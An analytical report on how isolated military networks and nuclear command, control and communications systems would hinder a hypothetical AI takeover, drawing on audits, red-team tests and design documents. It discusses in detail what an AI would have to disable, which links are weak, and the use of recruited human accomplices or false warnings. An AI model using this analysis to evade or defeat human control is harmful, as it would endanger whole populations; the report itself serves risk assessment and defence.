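# Isolated Military Networks and Nuclear Command Systems as Obstacles to an AI Takeover

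## What an attacker would have to disable

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems, pursuing goals that people did not intend, gain lasting control over human societies. States have armed forces, nine of them have nuclear weapons, and at least some would presumably fight back. Several accounts of takeover therefore rely on an AI hacking well enough to leave states unable to resist. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives one such account in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines a large population of AIs that break into computer systems worldwide until they can "disable or control most others' equipment". An author at the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, similarly allows that a superintelligent AI might override cyber defences and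 disable an enemy's command systems, although in that scenario the AI serves a state.

Armed forces isolate, duplicate and harden their most important systems because they know other states would like to disable them. Researchers who described their AI extinction scenarios in Scientific American concluded that a hostile AI would have to gain control over key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, and they thought each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out". The difficulty depends a good deal on exactly what the attacker has to disable.

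### Stealing resources and stopping a military

A hostile AI could use hacking to gain resources, such as money, computing power and access to other people's systems, or to neutralise a state, leaving it unable to respond with organised force for as long as the attacker needs. Karnofsky's AIs do the first: they earn money by trading, rent servers through human allies and exploit security holes in the servers of the companies that run them. Takeover stories often combine the two, partly because resources gained early would help with the fighting later. But success at theft is weak evidence that an AI could neutralise a state, because a thief can fail most of the time and still profit, for example by opening ten accounts out of a thousand. An attacker who silences nine military commands out of ten may have achieved very little if the tenth can still strike.

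Breaking into every target is much harder than breaking into at least one. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 30 percent chance of breaking into each of ten targets, and that the attempts are independent. The chance of breaking into at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent, while the chance of breaking into all ten is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. Even an attacker with a 90 percent chance against each target would break into all ten only about 35 percent of the time. With thirty targets, that falls to about 4 percent.

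That calculation assumes that an attacker's chances against each command are independent, which may well be false. If all ten commands run the same software with the same undiscovered flaw, an attacker who finds it can get into all of them, and the chance of disabling all ten rises back towards 90 percent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent systems. Jon Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends building nuclear command systems out of dissimilar parts for this reason, though he notes that such parts are much harder to make work together.

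An attack meant to neutralise a state has to take effect everywhere at about the same time, because the first failure warns the operators of everything else. Thieves, by contrast, can spread their work over years and abandon any victim who notices. According to Lindsay, defenders can often repair the effects of a cyber operation once they discover it, and almost every such operation needs custom engineering and a lot of prior intelligence about the particular target. He says that criminals and spies flourish at the low end of cyber conflict, but that the difficulty of gaining covert control over nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated". He still thinks that most nuclear-armed states have some ability to penetrate such systems. Lindsay was writing about human hackers, however, and a large population of capable AIs might easily supply the custom engineering. *Superintelligence and the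 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats AI as a potent tool for undermining cyber defence as well as for improving it.

One surviving force might be enough to defeat a takeover if the AI depends on a modest number of buildings with power and cooling, because a bomber wing could attack them. Karnofsky grants that humans could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are, which is why his AIs need a protected headquarters before they move openly. But a submarine's missiles would be of little use against an AI that had spread over many hidden sites or ran unnoticed on ordinary companies' hardware. The AI also does not have to disable a military by hacking, and Karnofsky considers concealment, human allies, and enough destructive power to make governments hesitate. Showing that hacking alone could not neutralise the major powers would therefore rule out only one route.

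Attacks on civilian infrastructure fit neither aim neatly. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios interviewed seven security specialists, some of them former senior officials, about how a large attack using AI might unfold, and several pointed to water and electricity utilities. Such an attack could do terrible harm and slow a country's mobilisation, but it would not by itself stop a submarine, which makes its own power, from firing.

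### The systems in question

A computer system has an air gap when it has no connection to outside networks such as the internet. One example is a computer in a locked room, where staff carry in every new file on a disk. A classified network carries a government's secret data and is kept separate from the internet, but it often spans thousands of machines and sites. The US military's SIPRNet, which carries information up to the level of Secret, is a well-known example.

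NC3 (nuclear command, control and communications) is the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, support the decision about how to respond, and carry orders to nuclear forces. It includes missile-warning radars and the crews of aircraft that relay orders to submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* reports that the Air Force alone owns more than 100, and adds that even the fullest descriptions leave out many ordinary military networks and sensors connected with the nuclear ones. An attacker trying to hack the nuclear command system would therefore face a large and mixed collection of systems.

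Everything in that collection has to meet two demands. Positive control is assurance that nuclear weapons can be used when properly ordered, for example through a backup radio that still reaches bombers after the main command post is lost. Negative control is assurance that nobody can use the weapons without a proper order, for example through a rule that two people must act together to fire a missile. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (Futter 2016), a Royal United Services Institute paper, treats the tension between the two as the central problem of nuclear command. It uses the political scientist Peter Feaver's term for this tension, the "always/never dilemma," because the weapons must always work when leaders direct them to and never work otherwise.

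The United States sends a nuclear launch order as an emergency action message, a short authenticated instruction to nuclear forces. A submarine on patrol would receive the message by very-low-frequency radio, and its crew would check that it was genuine before acting on it.

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A submarine provides it by staying hidden while warheads destroy its country's airfields and missile silos, then firing. Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack, before any weapon lands. For example, a president might order silo-based missiles launched while radars show the enemy's warheads still on their way.

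A force that plans to absorb a first strike and then retaliate must still be able to receive orders, so an attacker would target its communications. A force that launches on warning depends less on its communications surviving the attack and far more on accurate sensors. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative interview *Risky Business*, Futter says the countries for which the cyber threat is most serious include those that keep their weapons on high alert and those whose nuclear and conventional forces share command and warning systems.

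### Degrees of isolation

Even official usage of "air gap" is looser than the yes-or-no property people often have in mind. In the US government definition of *logical perimeter* in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, "air gap" is the common name for the place where an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output. A network with a physical link to the outside could qualify if a person carefully reviewed what left it.

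A standalone machine comes closest to the strict meaning of "isolated" because it has no link to any other computer. An attacker has to reach it through a person, something that person carries in, or a component that someone tampered with before delivery. Staff must install every update by hand, so such machines often run old software with known flaws.

An isolated network connects many machines only to each other, except at controlled transfer points where staff move files in and out, sometimes through hardware that lets data flow only one way. Getting in is still hard, but malicious software that crosses at one transfer point may then spread quickly, because administrators have tended to guard the boundary more closely than the interior. The people who run the network also have to move data across that boundary all the time to do their jobs.

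A classified network may not be physically separate from civilian ones. It can run between bases over lines leased from commercial telephone companies, with encryption equipment at each end, and its designers rely on the encryption to keep it separate. An intruder who controlled the telephone company's equipment could not read the traffic or insert a believable message, but could cut the line. Whether such a network counts as isolated depends on whether the concern is stolen secrets, false orders or lost communication.

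Futter assumes that nuclear command systems are "almost certainly air-gapped" from the wider internet but "by no means invulnerable". He expects their isolation to weaken as states modernise, since newer systems tend to contain more software and more connections. The Congressional Research Service reports that the US Defense Department has looked to commercial systems for future improvements to nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

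### Degrading, disabling and taking over

An attacker that gains some access to a command system might degrade it, so that messages arrive late, out of order or with pieces missing. It might disable the system, so that nothing gets through for as long as the attacker needs. Or it might take the system over and issue orders through it. American doctrine makes roughly the same distinction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* reports that an attack can aim "to degrade, disrupt, or destroy" a target, to "a specified level for a specified time", or "to control or change" the adversary's information and networks.

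The qualification about level and time distinguishes a degraded command system from a disabled one. An army that loses its main network for an afternoon but sends orders by radio and motorcycle has a degraded command system. If it loses the network, the radio and the motorcycles for a month, its command system is effectively disabled. Takeover scenarios seldom include how long the loss of communications would have to last.

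An attacker could degrade the link to a missile submarine by interfering with the radio signal, without knowing any secrets. To disable the link, the attacker would have to block every transmitter and every alternative path. To take it over, the attacker would need a message in the right format that passes authentication, and a crew that believes it. Jamming would not help the attacker get the codes. Even if the attacker had them, real orders from other transmitters could still contradict the false one.

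The always/never tension is another reason to treat the three attacks separately, because protecting against one can weaken protection against another. Lindsay observes that weapons kept apart from the command system and covered with safeguards against unauthorised launch are more likely to be destroyed or deactivated in a crisis. These measures make an arsenal harder for an attacker to fire but easier to disable. The reverse is true of weapons kept ready for immediate launch. Similarly, every extra communication channel gives a genuine order one more path, but it also adds equipment and software that an intruder might get into. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, links what cyber operations can achieve to how a network is built, including how centralised it is and how much its parts depend on each other. An audit that finds a flaw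 in a command system therefore does not establish which of the three attacks the flaw would permit.

The separation isn't complete. An intruder with full control of a computer that processes messages could delay, delete or alter them, and whether anyone downstream caught the alteration would depend on checks elsewhere. Futter adds that espionage can turn into sabotage without warning, and that intrusions with different purposes often look the same to the defender.

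An attacker could also get weapons fired without taking over the systems that fire them. Futter distinguishes "disabling" attacks on nuclear systems, which stop weapons or communications from working, from "enabling" attacks, which help to bring about a launch or explosion. His enabling attacks include deceiving early-warning systems into reporting an attack that is not happening. Authentication would not stop the resulting launch order, because the order would be genuine, given by leaders who had been deceived. Defenders can require agreement between sensors that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that an attacker has to fool both consistently. Even a successful deception might not help an AI take over, because the state would probably have fired at another state, and the return fire may destroy the power stations and data centres on which the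 AI runs.

### Public evidence and secret evidence

Nobody outside a few governments has seen a full test of whether a capable attacker could do these things to a modern command system. The public evidence is indirect and includes design documents, audits and security tests, accounts of accidents and break-ins, the record of cyber operations in recent wars, war games, tests of AI hacking ability, announcements about AI inside military networks, and scenario analyses by researchers. Some of it is detailed. For instance, the Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) goes through the vulnerabilities of the major American NC3 systems one by one.

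The results that would answer the most questions are classified. The Congressional Research Service notes that US law requires the Defense Department to assess the cyber resilience of NC3 every year, and Congress has also ordered an independent review of the safety and security of nuclear weapons and their command systems. The public knows that these assessments exist but very little about what they found. Information about the attacking side is also restricted. The table of contents of the US military's manual on cyberspace operations, *JP 3-12*, lists an appendix called "Classified Planning Considerations for Cyberspace Operations". The 2018 edition was public. The December 2022 revision is unclassified, but only people with Defense Department access cards can read it, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’*.

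Other nuclear-armed states publish less. Futter calls the data on their computer accidents very limited and says national security organisations everywhere are extremely reluctant to admit break-ins. Some of this silence surely hides bad news, but governments also keep quiet about failed attacks and successful defences, since disclosing either would help the next attacker. Insiders are not certain either. Futter quotes General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, who said in one interview that he was confident the nuclear command system had no significant vulnerability that worried him, and in another that "we don't know what we don't know".

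## How the systems are built: evidence from published design documents

The layout of the American nuclear command system is much less secret than the results of its tests. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public handbook from 2020, describes the main equipment and procedures, and former officials and think tanks have described much of the rest. These documents can't show that a particular computer is free of flaws, because they describe what the designers intended, but they are useful for seeing how many different obstacles an attacker would face and which of those have little to do with computers.

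### From warning to launch order

If another state fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the engines within minutes. Large radars in the United States, Greenland and Britain would pick up the missiles about 10 to 20 minutes after launch, according to *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (2019) by John Harvey, a former senior Pentagon official for nuclear programmes. Staff at the warning centres would then speak to the sensor sites to confirm what their automated displays showed, and the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, would judge whether an attack was under way. An intruder who altered those displays would also have to fool the people at the radar, who have their own equipment to look at.

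The assessment goes to the President, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff on an emergency conference call. The Federation of American Scientists describes a scripted series of such calls, which begins with a check of the warning data and ends with the transmission of orders. A missile from another continent leaves 15 to 30 minutes for all of this, and one from a nearby submarine leaves only a few minutes. If the President decides to fire, he identifies himself with codes on a card he carries and picks from attack options in a briefcase that a military aide keeps near him.

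The warning sensors detect missiles and aircraft, so an AI takeover might not set off any of them. The President would then have to start the process based on other intelligence. He would probably have more time, but his advisers would agree much less about who the enemy was and where to aim.

Harvey lists the people who could receive the President's decision: the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command (which is responsible for nuclear forces), the colonel on duty in the Pentagon's command centre, and the general or admiral aboard a command aircraft. To stop the order at this stage, an attacker would have to cut the President off from all of them.

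The Pentagon command centre, working with Strategic Command, turns the decision into an emergency action message and sends it out by several routes at once. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators, which are time-sensitive codes issued to them beforehand. Missile crews in underground launch centres, submarine crews and bomber crews then follow their own procedures. Bomber crews can still turn back after take-off, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Most US weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone supplies the right code.

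### Parallel routes and the thin line

Telephone lines and undersea cables carry some of the traffic, and the U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges that not all the phone lines are secure. Cables have plenty of capacity, but they follow fixed paths, often through other people's property, and an enemy can cut them.

Military satellites reach almost everywhere. The current constellation, called Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF), uses signals that are hard to jam. But it has only a handful of satellites, and Russia and China have been building weapons that can attack them. General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, complained in 2017 that the missile-warning satellites, also few and expensive, were "big, fat, juicy targets".

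Very-low-frequency (VLF) radio uses waves at least ten kilometres long, which penetrate some way into seawater, so a submarine crew can receive orders without surfacing. VLF signals carry data very slowly, so messages are limited to short coded texts. The low data rate also gives an intruder very little capacity to deliver malicious software, though the receiving equipment still has to process whatever arrives.

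Orders can also come from aircraft. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, trails a long wire antenna to transmit VLF orders to submarines. Its crew can also stand in for the ground command post, and can launch land-based Minuteman missiles if the underground launch centres are out of action. Launch centres do sometimes fail, as in 2010, when crews lost contact with fifty missiles. A larger aircraft, the E-4B, serves as a flying headquarters for the President and defence secretary. Cortino and Murphy (2026) write in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* that at least one of the four E-4Bs is always in the air, whereas the Defense Department claims only that one is always ready to take off within minutes.

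These routes differ physically as well as organisationally. CSIS's *Resilient Communications for Command and Control of Nuclear Forces*, a brief from a Washington think tank, distinguishes radio waves that follow the ground, waves that bounce off the upper atmosphere, and relays through aircraft or satellites. Planners want all of them because nuclear explosions can black out some for minutes or hours and leave others usable. This variety also helps against hackers, since malicious software in a satellite terminal doesn't interfere with a radio wave from an aircraft, though it helps much less if one computer prepares the messages for both.

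Much of this equipment serves day-to-day command and crisis management, and the military expects to lose some of it in a nuclear war. The thin line is the small set of links that must keep working even then. According to Harvey, the design goal is two survivable, physically distinct links between the President and the forces, two-way where possible. At minimum, a short one-way message must get through.

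An attacker who wanted to silence American nuclear forces could therefore ignore most of the nuclear command system and concentrate on the thin line. But the thin line is probably the part that depends least on ordinary computer networks and that its designers worried most about losing.

Published counts of the whole system largely trace back to one estimate. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, give more than 200 systems, while Cortino and Murphy give over 250 components. Both cite editions of the Congressional Research Service primer, which attributes its figure of 250 to "some" without naming them, and nobody has published a list of the systems.

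Counting the backups also doesn't show how independent they are. The E-6B aircraft relays orders to submarines and backs up both the ground command post and the missile launch centres, so a fault that grounded the fleet would weaken three of the backups at once. The Congressional Research Service notes that the fleet flies mainly from one base in Oklahoma. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the command aircraft depend on airfields, refuelling tankers and safe airspace, and that many of the important ground sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs.

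### What each protection stops

In these documents, "hardened" usually means protected against nuclear explosions. The Defense Department requires the most important facilities and equipment to resist electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can destroy electronics over a wide area. Shielding against the pulse does not stop malicious software. Preparing for nuclear war has still helped indirectly against hackers, because designers had to assume that they would lose many sites at once and need replacements of a different kind.

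Isolation stops an attacker who has only an internet connection, but not an insider or someone who tampers with equipment before delivery. It doesn't stop jamming either, since a radio receiver has to accept outside signals to work. Warning sensors have the same problem, because a radar disconnected from every other computer still has to take in whatever signals reach it from the sky.

American nuclear command is also only partly isolated. Saltini and colleagues quote a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that most NC3 systems support both nuclear and conventional missions. The Defense Department's list of communication routes includes commercial satellites. Some critical parts are isolated, and the designers tried to make those parts sufficient on their own.

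**Old special-purpose hardware** has been the best-known protection. Until 2019, the Air Force's Strategic Automated Command and Control System, which passes emergency messages to nuclear units, ran on a 1970s computer design and stored data on eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force then replaced the disks with solid-state storage. An attacker couldn't reach the old machine over the internet, and ordinary malicious software wouldn't have run on it.

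Part of that protection came from the scarcity of people who understood the machine. That scarcity is a weak barrier against an AI that has read all the surviving manuals and can write code for an obsolete processor as readily as for a new one. The rest came from the need to get physically close to the machine, which better programming skills don't remove. Old hardware also breaks down, and repairs become harder as spare parts and experienced technicians disappear, so a defender can lose a link without being attacked.

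Authentication protects against forged orders. Crews hold the sealed codes in advance, so an intruder who controlled the communications network wouldn't necessarily find them there. An old stolen code shouldn't help much either, because the codes are time-sensitive. But authentication doesn't prevent an attacker from blocking or delaying a genuine message, and it works only if the codes have stayed secret since they were generated. Public documents give almost no detail about how the codes are generated.

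Two-person rules stop a lone crew member who has gone mad or taken a bribe. The military also splits knowledge so that no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps in arming or firing a weapon. Neither measure would help much if both crew members received the same convincing false message, because they would check it against the same codes and reach the same conclusion. The rules protect only against unwanted launches, and they slightly help an attacker who wants to keep a state from firing, since one frightened or confused person can delay a crew.

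**Submarines on patrol** stop an attacker from destroying or sabotaging the whole force at its bases. Harvey writes that the United States keeps several missile submarines at sea at all times, and that a growing share of its strategic warheads is on them. He calls them "inherently survivable", "at least for the time being". A submarine in port has much less protection because contractors and equipment come and go. At sea, the weak point is the link to shore, and a crew that hears nothing needs a rule for what to do next.

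### Acting without headquarters

States have set quite different rules for what their nuclear forces do when they lose communication. An older Federation of American Scientists page on bomber radios mentions a "positive control turn around point", where a bomber crew goes home unless it has an order to continue, so cutting every link to the bombers would in effect prevent the attack. More recently, the organisation has found no public evidence that American submarine captains carry instructions for a total loss of communication, so an attacker who blocked every path to a submarine might keep it from firing as well.

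Blocking the President alone would achieve less, because if the ground command centres stop working, the general or admiral on the airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under procedures for passing authority down the chain of command. The crew can then send orders to submarines and launch Minuteman missiles without help from Washington or Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. The procedures are classified, including how far this authority goes and what has to happen first.

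American planners were never fully confident in these arrangements. Harvey describes the Cold War scenario that worried them most, in which a Soviet submarine close to the coast fired a low-flying cruise missile at Washington with little or no warning, followed immediately by an attack on the missile silos. He says "we never adequately solved this problem". But his example is a physical attack that kills the President and the people around him, while breaking into a network and cutting off calls leaves them alive and aware that something is wrong.

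Each British prime minister writes letters of last resort, which give instructions to the captains of the country's four missile submarines. Each submarine carries its letter on paper in a safe, and the captain opens it only if Britain appears to have suffered a catastrophic attack and all communication with the government has ceased. Before opening it, the captain reportedly checks, among other things, whether the BBC is still broadcasting. The contents are secret, and a prime minister may well have ordered the captain not to retaliate. But an attacker who had cut every military link to the submarine still couldn't count on it to do nothing, and couldn't change the letter by hacking.

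The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in the 1980s. Most of what the public knows about it comes from Soviet veterans, whose accounts the journalist David Hoffman collected in his book *The Dead Hand*. They said the leadership could activate Perimeter during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and contact with the leadership had been lost, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country, broadcasting firing orders to the surviving missiles. Russian officers have said that the system still exists, though its present form is unknown. The United States had its own rocket for broadcasting orders, the Emergency Rocket Communications System, whose origins Cortino and Murphy date to 1961.

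On this account, silence alone wouldn't set Perimeter off, because the crew also needs evidence of nuclear explosions. An AI that cut off the Kremlin without using nuclear weapons might not meet the conditions. It would still be taking a considerable risk, because it would have to know the current conditions and that no officer would act outside them.

China appears to rely much more on central control. Its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs, holds authority over nuclear weapons, and for decades China kept most of its warheads in storage apart from the missiles. Saltini and colleagues describe Chinese nuclear command as much simpler than the American and Russian systems, with no Cold War hardware to adapt. There is little public evidence of a Chinese arrangement for launching nuclear weapons after the leadership is lost. If there isn't one, cutting off the leadership would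 do more damage there than in Britain. Saltini and colleagues also say that India and Pakistan place their command hubs close to their political centres, which raises concerns about single points of failure.

So the effect of cutting off a government depends a good deal on which one it is, and an AI trying to neutralise all the nuclear states would have to deal with the hardest cases. These arrangements make a takeover more dangerous for everyone, but they all assume that the enemy is another state with territory to hit. A British submarine captain who opens the prime minister's letter after an AI takeover might find instructions to retaliate but no sensible target.

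### Conventional forces

A government would most likely use conventional forces against an AI, since few leaders would want to fire a nuclear weapon at a data centre, least of all one in their own country. Conventional forces also need far more communication than nuclear forces. A missile submarine can act on one short message, while an army on the move needs a constant flow of target locations, supply requests and changes of plan.

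*Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the British Foreign Office, looks at how militaries now handle that flow (C2 means command and control). Cloud services, satellites, communications networks and undersea cables increasingly support critical military functions, and many belong to companies that defence ministries don't directly control. RAND says that AI and better sensors can make command faster, but that greater connectivity gives attackers more targets, both over networks and physically.

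Dependence on a few large providers could also lead to common-cause failures. If the armed forces of several allies run their planning software on the same company's cloud, one successful attack on that company could disrupt all of them. However, the big providers employ many security staff and can quickly fix a flaw across their whole service, unlike most defence ministries. *Appraising the State of Play of C4ISR Infrastructure within NATO*, a paper from the Dutch think tank HCSS, says that 70 percent of undersea cables are vulnerable to cyber threats, though the figure depends heavily on what counts as vulnerable. The paper also praises Ukraine's use of commercial systems such as the satellite internet service Starlink, which it says NATO cannot yet match at scale.

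RAND's findings suggest that conventional command is easier to disrupt than to control. Jamming, cyberattacks and strikes on key sites are relatively accessible to attackers and often hard to trace. They do the most damage to forces that depend on constant coordination between land, sea, air, space and cyber units. Backups reduce the effect, and a battalion that loses its cloud service still has its weapons, officers and usually some radios. RAND recommends that forces train to operate with degraded systems.

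How much this helps depends on what the forces have to do. Bombing a known building takes little communication, but finding an AI that had spread across thousands of sites would need intelligence from many agencies and countries. Most of that intelligence travels over the civilian networks that the AI would be best placed to attack. Disrupting them could easily keep an army from finding the AI, even though the army might still be able to fight.

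Conventional and nuclear systems partly overlap. AEHF satellites carry both kinds of traffic, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that in practice most of it is conventional. Harvey points out that attacking one of these satellites to disrupt ordinary military communications would also degrade nuclear communications. An AI that meant only to confuse an army could convince a government that a nuclear attack was coming.

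### Replacing the old equipment

The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command equipment. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate that maintaining and modernising the command system will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Published plans for the main communication and warning equipment are as follows.

| Present equipment | Planned replacement | Published timing |
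|---|---|---|
| E-6B relay and command aircraft | E-130J for relaying orders to submarines; a separate programme, still at an early stage, for the airborne command post | Late 2020s according to Cortino and Murphy; the Navy is extending the E-6B's life to 2038 |
| E-4B flying headquarters | E-4C | Mid to late 2030s |
| Infrared warning satellites | Six new satellites, two of them in polar orbits | First launch planned for 2026, polar launch for 2028 |
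| AEHF communication satellites | Evolved Strategic SATCOM | 2030s |

Putting the submarine relay and the command post on different types of aircraft would reduce one of the concentrations described above. The larger change is that the Defense Department now requires modern nuclear command systems to be able to work on internet-like networks, partly because of what presidents are likely to want. Harvey compares the President's Cold War task, picking an attack option within minutes, to a multiple-choice test, and the modern task to an essay. In a limited nuclear war, a president would want video conferences with allies, damage reports and perhaps a conversation with the enemy, and a channel built for short coded texts can't carry any of these.

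There are good security arguments for the new equipment. Engineers can patch modern software when they find a flaw, replace weak encryption and record network activity, which gives them some chance of noticing an intruder. With a machine from the 1970s, they may not be able to tell that anything is wrong until it stops working. Spreading sensors over many satellites also makes it harder for an enemy to blind the system by destroying a few.

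Futter, by contrast, is concerned about the extra software and connections in newer systems. Patching also carries a risk, because each update comes from outside and could be used for a supply-chain attack. Cortino and Murphy say that the move to internet-like networks makes it harder to ensure that the system keeps working in a degraded environment, since the new services may not have been tested under all the conditions they would face. The Federation of American Scientists describes a related problem with certification, the formal process by which the military establishes that a nuclear command system does exactly what it should. The process suits closed systems with known parts. According to the organisation, the military is already deploying spread-out networks faster than anyone can work out how to certify them, and these networks may contribute to nuclear command.

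Which side of this argument is stronger may depend on AI. If AI tools make software flaws easy to find, defenders can use them to repair their own code, provided they do so before an attacker gets in. The old machines can't be repaired that way, but an attacker has to reach them first. A military that installs connected software and then takes years to patch it would lose the protection of isolation without gaining the benefit of quick repairs. Strategic Command's plans to use AI within the nuclear command system would add more software.

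Replacement is slow. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Command and Control* (2006) already listed AEHF satellites among the upgrades in the Pentagon's budget request. The first reached orbit in 2010, and in 2024 the head of Strategic Command still described the command-post terminals as "nearing" full deployment. American crews will probably use old and new equipment side by side for at least the next decade. The Federation of American Scientists expects this mixture to create its own risks, because malicious software and false signals can enter wherever an old system exchanges data with a digital one.

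## What audits and security tests found

Official testers have tried to break into some military systems, and auditors have checked whether anyone fixed the flaws. The published findings mostly cover weapons under development, working headquarters and military base utilities, so the public has to judge nuclear command systems largely from tests of other equipment.

### Early warnings about nuclear systems

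In January 2013 the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, published *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*. The board sorted attackers into six tiers. Attackers in the bottom tiers use flaws that are already public, and those in the middle tiers find new ones. Attackers in the top two tiers can spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in well-protected systems, for instance by tampering with components before delivery. The board concluded that the United States could not be confident that its critical military computer systems would work if such an opponent attacked them.

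On nuclear forces, the board mainly criticized the military for not having assessed most of the systems end to end against a top-tier cyberattack. The military did regularly check the forces for reliability and readiness. A 2007 Air Force study had covered only part of the problem for land-based missiles. The board wanted Strategic Command to ensure that the command system and the weapons would remain available under such an attack. It did not report that anyone had found a way to block or forge a launch order.

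The board doubted that the Pentagon could protect all its conventional forces to the same standard. It suggested segregating a small part of them, such as twenty aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds. Twenty protected bombers would be a small force against another major power but might be enough against an AI that depended on a few known data centres.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a prominent scholar and critic of nuclear command, made a more alarming claim. In articles published years after the event, he wrote that a Pentagon team in the 1990s had found an electronic weakness in the naval broadcast network, which carries launch orders to missile submarines. According to him, outsiders might have been able to take control of a shore transmitter and send a launch order through it. He added that the Navy devised new procedures for validating orders and retrained its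 submarine crews.

Blair was well placed to hear about such things, having served in the launch centres and worked in the 1980s on a classified study of nuclear command for Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. But no official document confirming the episode appears to be public, and later writers generally rely on him, so it is probably best treated as a plausible report from one well-informed person. Even by his account, it isn't clear that a crew following the old procedures would have accepted the false order, although the change in procedures suggests that the Navy wasn't sure they would have rejected it.

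Other nuclear states have published nothing comparable. In March 2013 a senator asked General Kehler, then the head of Strategic Command, whether Russia and China could stop a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles. Kehler answered that he didn't know.

### Tests of new weapons

The fullest public account of what happens when testers attack military equipment is the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), which reviewed security assessments of weapons that the Pentagon tested between 2012 and 2017. In nearly all the major programmes that reached operational testing, testers found flaws that endangered the mission.

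Small teams often broke in quickly. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A third took over the operators' terminals and could see what they saw and manipulate the system. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators seldom noticed the test teams' intrusions. One team was deliberately "noisy" and still went undetected. In another test, the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so users had stopped paying attention to it. In a third, operators watched their system crash but did not suspect an attack, because unexplained crashes were normal for it.

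Most of the programme officials GAO met believed their systems were secure, and some dismissed the test results as unrealistic because the testers had started with access or information that an outsider would lack. National Security Agency officials told GAO that testers get these advantages to make up for short schedules and small budgets, limits that a serious adversary would not face. Repairs were also slow. One programme had fixed only one of twenty flaws from an earlier assessment, and its officials blamed a contractor's error.

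GAO withheld the names of the weapons, so readers cannot tell whether any of them belonged to nuclear forces. The test results mostly cover what happened after a team had reached a system, whereas an air gap is meant to keep attackers from reaching it. The tests are better evidence of how well operators detect attacks. An operator who mistakes an attack for an ordinary crash will not warn anyone else, which would help an attacker who has many systems to disable.

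Many of the failures were also basic, such as weak passwords and unencrypted communications. A competent programme office can fix these, so test results from 2012 to 2017 may no longer be accurate for the same weapons.

### The Pentagon's cyber assessments

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to check weapons independently of the services that buy them. Its Cyber Assessment Program tests working headquarters and networks. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 72 activities under the programme from October 2024 to September 2025. The table shows how many of these it lists under Strategic Command.

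| Activity in fiscal 2025 | Total | Listed under Strategic Command |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get physically into secure facilities | 9 | 1 |
| Assessments of effects on missions during exercises | 16 | 2 |
| Cooperative network tests and tabletop exercises | 12 | 1 |
| Assessments of American offensive tools, such as jamming and cyberattack | 12 | 0 |
| Long campaigns by red teams acting as an enemy | 6 | 0 |
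| Special projects, including AI and new networks | 17 | Not broken down by command |

The physical tests are the most relevant to air gaps. Teams tried to enter secure facilities to see whether an intruder could reach the computers inside. They found weaknesses at "multiple" facilities that made this possible and could have affected military missions, but DOT&E does not identify the facilities. An AI would need human accomplices, recruited or deceived, to repeat these break-ins, though perhaps only a few.

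DOT&E worked with Strategic Command throughout the year to assess and improve NC3's ability to survive cyberattack. During Global Thunder 2025, an annual nuclear exercise, assessors saw measurable improvements in the command's cyber defence. Defenders had become better at combining sensor data from several separate NC3 networks. This is one of the few recent official statements about NC3 cyber defence. It is favourable, but DOT&E gives no numbers and does not describe how good the defences were to begin with. The use of sensors also shows that these networks are monitored, which matters because an intruder can stay for a long time in an isolated network that nobody monitors.

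In the long campaigns, red teams keep their network access for extended periods and use what they gain in one command to prepare attacks on another. This is closer to how a patient state or AI would work than a test lasting a few days. The six campaigns covered the Air Force and five commands, but not Strategic Command. Some of the special projects dealt with NC3, but it is unclear whether a red team has spent months trying to get from an ordinary military network into a nuclear one.

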